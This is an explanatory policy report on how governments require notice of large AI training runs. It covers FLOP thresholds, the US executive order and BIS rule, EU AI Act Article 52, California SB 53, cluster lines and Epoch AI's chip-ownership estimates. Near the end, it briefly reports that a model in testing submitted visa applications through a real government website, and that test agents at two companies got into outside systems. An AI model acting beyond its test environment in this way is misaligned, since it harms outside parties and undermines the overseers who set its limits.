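# Government reporting of large AI training runs when few companies hold the chips

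## Large training runs and why governments ask to be told about them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It uses large amounts of data to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Since 2023, several governments have required companies to tell them about such runs, or have tried to. President Biden introduced a US requirement in an October 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked, and the European Union included one in its AI Act of 2024.

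These rules measure a run by how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The American order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the European act set its at 10^25. Below, "large run" means a run above 10^26 FLOP unless another figure is given. FLOP is an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled.

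### What happens in a run, and who takes part

Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and each error shifts its weights slightly. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the weights move towards whatever scored well. Pre-training used to take nearly all of the compute, but post-training's share has begun to grow. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. They add that they would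 probably not have foreseen this a year earlier.

After training, the developer runs the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference over its lifetime can use many times the compute of its training. Much of the same hardware can do both.

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of what training involves. Analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. A single chip would take longer than a human lifetime to finish a large run, so developers use clusters of many chips. Each chip does a share of the work, and fast networking connects them because they must keep exchanging results.

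Four parties matter to a reporting duty. The chip designer, most often Nvidia, has another firm manufacture its chips. The compute provider owns chips in data centres and rents out their use; the largest such companies are called hyperscalers. The frontier developer trains models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. The government receives the reports. A developer's report on its own training run is called a notification, and a compute provider's report on a customer's use of its chips is called a provider report. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, rents them to others and trains its own models on them.

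### Two ways to count the arithmetic

The first method starts from the design of the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter, or weight, is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how much each weight contributed to the error, takes about twice as many operations, or four more per weight. Some models, called "mixture of experts" models, send each token through only some of their weights, and only those active weights count.

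The formula leaves out some work, chiefly the step in which the model relates each token to the others in a passage, which takes more computation as passages get longer. The resulting error can be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues.

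The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%, and the usual length of a leading run at two to four months.

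Analysts can use each method to check the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 68 days for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a plausible length for a training run. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, their two estimates can differ by as much as a factor of two.

The hardware formula also shows how many chips a large run takes. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation, over 90 days (7.776 million seconds), one chip performs

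989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 32,500 H100s. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many, about 3,250.

These chip counts depend heavily on the assumptions. The central estimate for the larger run is 32,500 chips, but it would need 65,000 at 20% utilisation and fewer than 22,000 at 60%. Extending the run from 90 days to 120 would lower the central estimate to about 24,400. Training in 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes roughly twice as fast, would halve the central estimate if utilisation held up. A developer with good engineers or a willingness to train for longer could therefore use considerably fewer than 32,500 chips.

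It is also no longer exceptional. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The 32,500 chips in the example are about 2% of that. If the whole site worked on one job at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in roughly 47 hours. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would require some 162,500 H100s under the assumptions above.

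Under either formula, the total depends on which computation is counted. Published estimates often cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's act counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including post-training. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models let developers use either formula or another method of their own, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

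### Why compute

An official who wants early warning of a powerful new model cannot test it until training is well advanced. Before then, however, the developer has already chosen the number of parameters and the quantity of data and has set chips aside. Either formula turns those choices into an estimate of compute, the field's word for computing power and for the amount of it that a run uses.

The estimate matters because compute affects what the model can do. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in which a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute rises, provided that model size and data grow with it. Particular skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple sums, and then results jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends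 using a compute threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and warns against treating it as a measure of danger.

Because large training runs are expensive, a high reporting threshold excludes universities and most small firms with no need for a written exemption. Leading runs already cost tens of millions of dollars by early 2024, and Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier language models has grown fivefold a year.

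Then there is the hardware itself. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the fullest version of the case, and it rests on four properties of compute:

- It is detectable. A large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields and draws tens of megawatts of power.
- It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
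- It is quantifiable, since one can count chips and look up their rated speeds.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. When they wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main kind of AI chip.

The other inputs to AI do worse on these counts. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy, and once they are public, no one can take them back out of circulation. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Skilled people are hard to count or compare, and civil liberties rightly limit how a state may track them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and no one else can use a chip's capacity while one company is using it.

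Proposals to act on this go back to 2023. Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips keep logs of their own activity for regulators to inspect, and that the supply chain be monitored so that inspectors would know where the chips were. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that compute providers identify their largest customers, much as banks must under money-laundering rules. The American executive order followed that October and asked for reports from developers and from owners of large clusters. The paper by Sastry and colleagues came four months after the order, so it gave a general theory for a policy that already existed. It treats mandatory reporting as one of several routes to what it calls visibility, a government's ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Others include public information about chip purchases, an international registry of chips, and privacy-preserving monitoring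 of workloads. The reasoning is that a state cannot penalise a breach of a safety law if it never learns of it.

According to the same paper, finding a data centre does not reveal which models its chips are training. The owner would have to record and disclose how customers use the machines, which would sacrifice some privacy. The reports would also be an attractive target for spies. The authors disagreed about which of their measures were desirable.

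This literature is small, and the same names recur. Heim co-wrote one of the 2023 proposals, the 2024 paper and the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, and five of the 2024 paper's authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

### Three tests for a reporting duty

A reporting duty can fail in three different ways, and each failure needs its own remedy.

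Completeness means that developers report every run they should report. If a developer trains two models above the threshold and notifies the government of only one, its reporting is incomplete, even if that notification is accurate.

Correctness means that what is reported is true. A developer that uses 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a training run but declares 8 × 10^25, just under the American reporting threshold, has filed an incorrect report.

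A report is informative if the government learns something from it that it needs to know about AI development. A notification can be prompt and accurate but give officials only a large number, with no indication of what the model can do. Erben and colleagues see this problem in the earliest notifications, which may have limited value for judging a model's risks because they arrive before the model exists.

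The terms "completeness" and "correctness" come from nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For two decades its inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared, until they uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. According to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), the agency's board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete.

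*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same two standards to computing and requires, for completeness, that there be no undeclared large clusters and no undeclared large uses of clusters the authorities already know about. An inspector might be able to check the first condition with a map of data centres, but checking the second requires knowing what goes on inside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors also have a physical advantage, because nuclear material is radioactive and instruments can detect it at a border, while AI chips give off no such signal.

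### The argument for reporting

The case for expecting a reporting duty to work well while few companies hold the chips has four premises:

1. Large runs need many chips.
2. Few companies hold that many.
3. A government can therefore see who runs what.
4. What it sees tells it about the frontier of AI development.

The first premise rests on the arithmetic above, and its strength depends on the threshold, since many more organisations can obtain 3,250 chips than 32,500. The second needs quantitative evidence, such as Epoch AI's estimate that five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The third concerns what people do with chips rather than who owns them. Completeness and correctness both depend on it, because a government that knows every owner still has to learn of each run and confirm its size. Informativeness depends on the fourth premise, which relies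 on the scaling laws and on the assumption that the size of a run remains a good guide to which models are the most advanced.

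## Writing the duty to report: who, at what size and when

Anyone drafting a reporting duty has to decide who must report, how large a run triggers the duty, when the report is due, what goes into it, who may see it, and what happens to a company that does not report. American and European lawmakers have answered most of these questions differently.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to collect the reports. Commerce sent a first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the one-off survey quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. In the European Union, Article 52 of the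 AI Act has imposed the duty since August 2025. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier developers.

### Who reports

The 2023 order required two groups to report. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The second was any company, person or organisation that acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster. These owners had to report the cluster's location and computing power even if they trained nothing. This second duty would have given officials a list of places where a large run could happen, without relying on what developers chose to report.

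No one can be sure before training whether a model will do well at dangerous tasks, so "dual-use foundation model" is a poor trigger for an early report. BIS avoided this problem by tying the duty to technical criteria, as the law firm WSGR explained when the proposal came out. Any training run above the threshold would have to be reported, whatever the model turned out to be good at.

The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. An American company training a model in Norway would have had to report, but a Norwegian company using identical chips there would not. The EU requires reports from the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company and its chips are. A company could therefore have to report to both the United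 States and the EU. A foreign company that trained outside the United States and did not place its model on the EU market would not have to report to either.

BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. Zero was a serious possibility because the bureau said the line was above all or virtually all models then in use. With so few companies reporting, officials could know each one by name, but a single company's failure to report could leave them unaware of a large part of the frontier.

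### The size that triggers the duty

The US threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching to integer arithmetic. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the formula based on parameters and tokens does. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10^23, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

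A small change of wording between the order and the proposed rule could have mattered a good deal. The order applied to any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the rule applied to any training *run* that used more than that. The rule defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but did not settle whether separate processes add up. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and, some months later, 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.3 × 10^26, yet the company could argue that neither run exceeded the threshold. The EU's act avoids this problem by counting the cumulative computation used for training. California's law also adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Drafters have more reason to choose cumulative wording as post-training grows.

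Europe's threshold of 10^25 is lower than the American one, and crossing it brings more duties. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose a "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The American rule would only have required companies to file reports.

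### Why a fixed line catches more models every year

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months (log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years). A developer that always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute will therefore cross any fixed reporting threshold about 17 months after the leader, and one that uses a hundredth will cross it after about 34 months. By then every new model from the leader will be far above the threshold and the older models will still exist, so a threshold that at first covered only the frontier will cover much of the industry.

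Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates across those dates range from 25 to 2,007 models. That range is too wide for planning a regulator's staffing, but even the lowest estimate exceeds the number they want a regulator to examine, which is the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

They base this target mainly on what the regulator can handle. Each assessment takes scarce expertise, so a regulator facing hundreds of models would examine few of them well. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. At the growth rates they cite, compute at least doubles in six months, so the threshold has to allow for models built six months after it is set.

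Another option in the same study is to set the threshold relative to the largest training runs, for instance at a tenth of the largest known one. With Grok 4 as the largest, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the study's recommended figure. A moving threshold is harder for companies to plan around. It also depends on what the leading companies disclose, and they could time their disclosures to shift it.

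Better algorithms, by contrast, let developers reach a given capability with less and less compute, so a regulator that wants to catch every model with that capability would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would also bring in many older models. Erben and colleagues treat lowering it as a last resort. They leave policymakers to decide whether the purpose is to spot the first models to reach a new level of capability or to cover all models at a given level, but a target of 10 to 20 models only really makes sense for the first purpose.

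The argument for a higher threshold is partly about how the European rules bundle notification with more expensive duties. Notification alone costs a company little, and officials can set aside the notifications that don't interest them. A legislature worried about missing something could keep a low threshold for notification and set a higher one for the expensive duties.

### A cluster line three times too high

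The 2023 order had a second line, for clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. In H100s that is

10^20 / (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

Yet about 32,500 H100s can finish a reportable run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Their combined rated speed is 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a third of the cluster line. A cluster exactly on the line would need

10^26 / (0.40 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds

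or about 29 days. The two lines therefore fit together only for runs that last about a month, while leading runs usually last two to four.

The order did not specify a number format either. If H100s are counted at their 8-bit speed, about 50,500 of them reach the cluster threshold. But training in 8-bit also halves the number of chips needed for the run, to about 16,250, so the threefold gap remains.

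The developer still had to report any run above 10^26 FLOP, whatever the size of the cluster. But the gap in cluster reporting weakened the cross-check, because a company with 60,000 H100s did not have to report them. If the developer who trained on them also failed to report, the official list of clusters would contain no sign of the run. The order's instruction on cloud companies' foreign customers had the same gap, since its interim definition covered only runs above 10^26 FLOP on clusters above the size threshold.

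The order counted machines as one cluster only if they were in a single data centre and had network links of over 100 gigabits per second. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have been two clusters, neither of them reportable. BIS dropped the single-site condition, which would have let it add such sites together, and raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower links. It kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. To cover every cluster that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, the threshold would have to be about 3.2 × 10^19, and for a 120-day run about 2.4 × 10^19. Either change would require more owners to report.

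### When the report is due

BIS chose fixed dates: by the 15th of January, April, July and October, each company would have emailed the bureau a notice of any reportable activity planned for the next six months. This would have given BIS early notice only of runs planned well ahead. If a company decided on 20 April to start a 90-day run on 1 May, its next notice would be due on 15 July, when the run was five-sixths complete. BIS would then send its questions and the company would have 30 days to answer, by which time training would have finished.

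Other drafters might copy the proposal's rule on repeat filings. After its first notice, a company had to file every quarter until it had declared seven times in a row that it had nothing to report. A company that wanted to hide a run would have had to lie about it in writing, which is a bigger step than failing to report it.

Europe sets a deadline for each model instead of regular reporting dates. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version consolidated in July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that it will. The deadline can therefore depend on when the developer knows that the model will meet the condition. Erben and colleagues distinguish six points in a model's development when its eventual compute becomes clearer.

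| Point | When | What the developer knows | Drawback of a notice then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate parameter count, most compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments (small trials to predict how the full model will behave) | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | The method may still change |
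| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside | Little time for officials to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of real compute use | Much of the money already committed |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The exact total | Too late to prevent anything |

The study picks the fourth point, when the developer has set aside the chips and can confidently estimate the total compute but has not yet used most of it. Before then, the estimate may still change a lot, and a regulator would receive notices of runs that never happen. The choice also fits the legal wording, since this is the earliest practical moment at which a developer can be said to know.

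The dates are informed guesses. Developers keep most of their procedures private, and Erben and colleagues rely partly on the assumption that companies plan carefully before spending so much money. Their figures also vary. They give "days to two weeks" before training in the table, one to three weeks in one part of the summary, and three to four weeks in another. The two-week allowance makes it even less certain that notice will arrive before training starts. A developer that commits its chips ten days before training could lawfully send its notice four days after training began.

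A notice on the first day of a training run still gives officials months to prepare if they want to test the finished model, but it is too late if they want to prevent the run or put conditions on it. Neither BIS's proposal nor Article 52 created a power to stop a training run, so a few days' delay matters less under either than it first appears to.

All six points assume a run with a beginning and an end. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which a model keeps learning and compute builds up without a clear start. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer should then give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the compute threshold within a set period. If one company heavily post-trains another's model, Erben and colleagues would require notice once the combined compute is reasonably certain to cross the threshold.

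### What goes in the report and who sees it

Article 52 requires the information needed to show that the model has met the condition. Erben and colleagues propose that a notice at the point of commitment include the number and type of chips for each training phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the method behind the compute estimate, the shortest and longest expected duration, and a timetable. If the notice also included the parameter count and the number of tokens, an official could check the total with both formulas. Erben and colleagues would have the developer send fuller information after training and again when the model is final. They also mention asking developers to predict their model's test results, which would let a regulator judge how well a company understands what it is building.

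The first American notice would have contained very little beyond the planned activities. Developers would then have answered a questionnaire about current and planned training, protection against theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws. BIS could add other questions on safety, reliability or national security. The answers would have made the reports much more informative than a compute figure alone, though not necessarily comparable with one another. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported for the Associated Press that developers did not yet have to follow a common testing standard when the first reports fell due in January 2024.

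The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS therefore presented its questions as an industry survey, which a statute written for AI oversight would not have required. It wanted to know how many companies could build such models, whether military suppliers could rely on them, and whether the government should pay to encourage particular kinds of development.

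That basis also brought strong secrecy, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing such survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. Companies may be franker if they know that rivals will not read their answers. But outsiders cannot tell whether the survey of January 2024 reached every developer it should have, or whether the answers were true. In its proposal, BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, though companies would send their first notices by ordinary email.

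The EU plans for somewhat more openness. Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The article sets no date for the first list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Even a complete list would cover only models classified as having systemic risk, so it might omit runs that failed or produced models the developer never released. Outsiders could still compare the list with independent estimates of training compute and ask about any missing models.

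### What happens to a company that stays silent

Anyone who wilfully fails to comply with an information demand under the Defense Production Act can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run, so any deterrence would have had to come from the threat of prosecution and the damage to relations with the government.

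European penalties are much larger. The European Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum is $600 million. The Commission can also request information, demand access to a model, require measures to reduce risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. During that year the Commission's AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers to start with them.

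If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, it can designate the model on its own initiative. A provider that does notify may argue that its model, although above the threshold, is exceptional and poses no such risk. The Commission then decides whether to accept the argument.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties, so it evidently had a working idea of who they were. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. But three civil-society groups complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they urge the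 EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What remains of the American duty

No general federal duty to report a training run appears to be in force in late 2026. The order that created one has been revoked. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a tracker of AI policy, still lists the BIS rule meant to carry out that order as a proposal, but the entry is based on a copy from November 2024, two months before the revocation. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order a new survey for as long as Congress keeps the Act's powers in force.

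Two newer federal arrangements do not replace the duty to report. The first is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The order contains no compute threshold and no duty to report training, and its section on the framework may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

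This framework resembles the Biden-era requirement only fairly loosely, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes it as a close match. The Biden-era duty applied from the time a developer planned a training run, whether or not it meant to release the model. The new framework covers models that developers choose to submit, shortly before others get to use them. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP without telling anyone and still comply with the 2026 order.

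Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework works in practice. The White House finalised it in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order does not publicly define a covered model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. If that is right, officials have more influence over releases than the order's text suggests, but such a system would still not give them notice of training.

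The second arrangement covers incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents at once. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the task force called this an obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement. A senior Pentagon official is now designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An incident report may reveal that an unreleased model exists, but a large training run that causes no incident produces no report.

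Other ideas remain proposals. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). An official might well find information about what models can do or how companies build them more useful than the size of a run.

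### The states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to announce a training run before it starts, even though starting a run of that size is enough to bring them under the law.

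SB 53 has a different aim from a training notice. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while allowing government bodies to check their claims. They add that it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) characterises all three laws by transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York and Illinois therefore probably do not require notice before training either, though this would need to be confirmed in the statutes themselves.

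### Models that never reach the market

This leaves the EU's AI Act as the main law that requires a company to tell a government about a model because of its training compute. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Training is plainly a kind of development, so a broad reading of the exemption would cover every training run until the model is released.

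That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which requires notice once it becomes known that a model *will* cross the threshold, often before training has finished. Under the Commission's guidance, providers should notify when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to apply the notification duty during development only if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe. A developer with no such plans may never have to notify.

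The hard case is a model that a company keeps for its own use, for instance to write code or help with research on its successor. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, would exempt models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. The recital does not make clear whether an internal research assistant qualifies. A company could argue that it does, and the Commission could answer that a model which helps to build the next commercial product is essential to that product.

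The dispute began to matter in practice this autumn, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked both companies how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies' safety practices have changed. Some lawyers think the research exemption puts these tests outside the act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, an October 2026 report by The Next Web. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not describe an agent escaping from a test.

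Erben and colleagues seem to accept the narrower scope, since they discuss undeclared runs in order to ensure that companies with large computing resources have not deployed models in the EU market without notice. By that standard, European reporting could be complete even if the largest run in the world went unreported. The abandoned American rule would have covered such a run if an American company, or anyone in the United States, carried it out. California comes closer than the EU to covering it, since SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But those summaries concern models that already exist, so the state may not learn of a model until long after its training has ended.

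## Counting who has enough chips for a large run

To judge whether reporting is complete, an official needs to compare the notifications with a list of everyone who could have carried out a large run. The surest way to build that list is to count chips. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 90 days on about 32,500 H100-equivalents. Any company that owns or rents that many belongs on the list, whatever it says it uses them for.

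The official would count the chips sold, then work out who owns them and who uses them. Epoch AI has tried all of this from public documents, without the power to compel answers. A government has that power, which the Commerce Department used in its January 2024 survey, so an official should be able to improve on the estimates below.

### How many chips there are, and who makes them

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the industry's total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounted for over 13 million of these, or roughly 65%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), which it designs mainly for its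 own data centres, made up almost 4 million more. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia's share as 90%, but they counted only GPUs, which excludes TPUs.

Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. Taiwan's TSMC makes both Nvidia's AI chips and Google's TPUs, so it made the chips behind at least 85% or so of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Its order book would be the closest available record to a complete count of the world's AI chips. But TSMC sells to chip designers and their partners, so an official with the order book could see how many chips Nvidia ordered but not where Nvidia sent them.

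Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI therefore works backwards from money:

chips sold = revenue from a type of chip ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Its executives' remarks to investors give a fair idea of how that revenue divides between types of chip, and analysts and press reports provide the prices. In the year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion. If 80% of that came from the H100 and its close relative the H200, at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. The full model repeats this calculation for each quarter, with a range for each price.

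One good check on the result is a statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. An outside estimate this close is good enough for following the industry, but less so for accounting for every large run. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the 460,000 missing from the model's estimate are equivalent to over 1.1 million H100s, enough to carry out about 35 large runs at once.

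Counting in H100-equivalents also introduces some error. Epoch AI converts chips by their top rated speed for 8-bit numbers, but the figure of 32,500 assumes training in 16-bit numbers. The conversion still holds for chips that, like the H100, do 16-bit arithmetic at about half their 8-bit speed. Even then, two chips with equal ratings can perform differently on real work.

An official would need only recent sales records to account for most of the computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the last two years would account for 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%, of all computing power ever sold. This growth also means that any count soon goes out of date, including the end-2025 figures used here.

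### Who owns them

Nvidia tells investors roughly how much it depends on its largest customers, but it does not publish what each customer bought. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it said the top five cloud companies and hyperscalers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these five to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta, and divides the revenue among them using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta at 9.3%.

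Epoch AI then compares those shares with what the companies spend. Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about 11% in 2024. Had it stayed there in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending just as Meta was building more AI data centres. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also allows for the discount that the largest customers get. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

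(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

Because each of these inputs is uncertain, Epoch AI draws values for them at random from plausible ranges thousands of times, then reports the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results. The estimates for different companies are partly correlated. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, most of its customers also own more than estimated. An overlap between two companies' ranges therefore does not show that the company with the lower estimate might own more chips.

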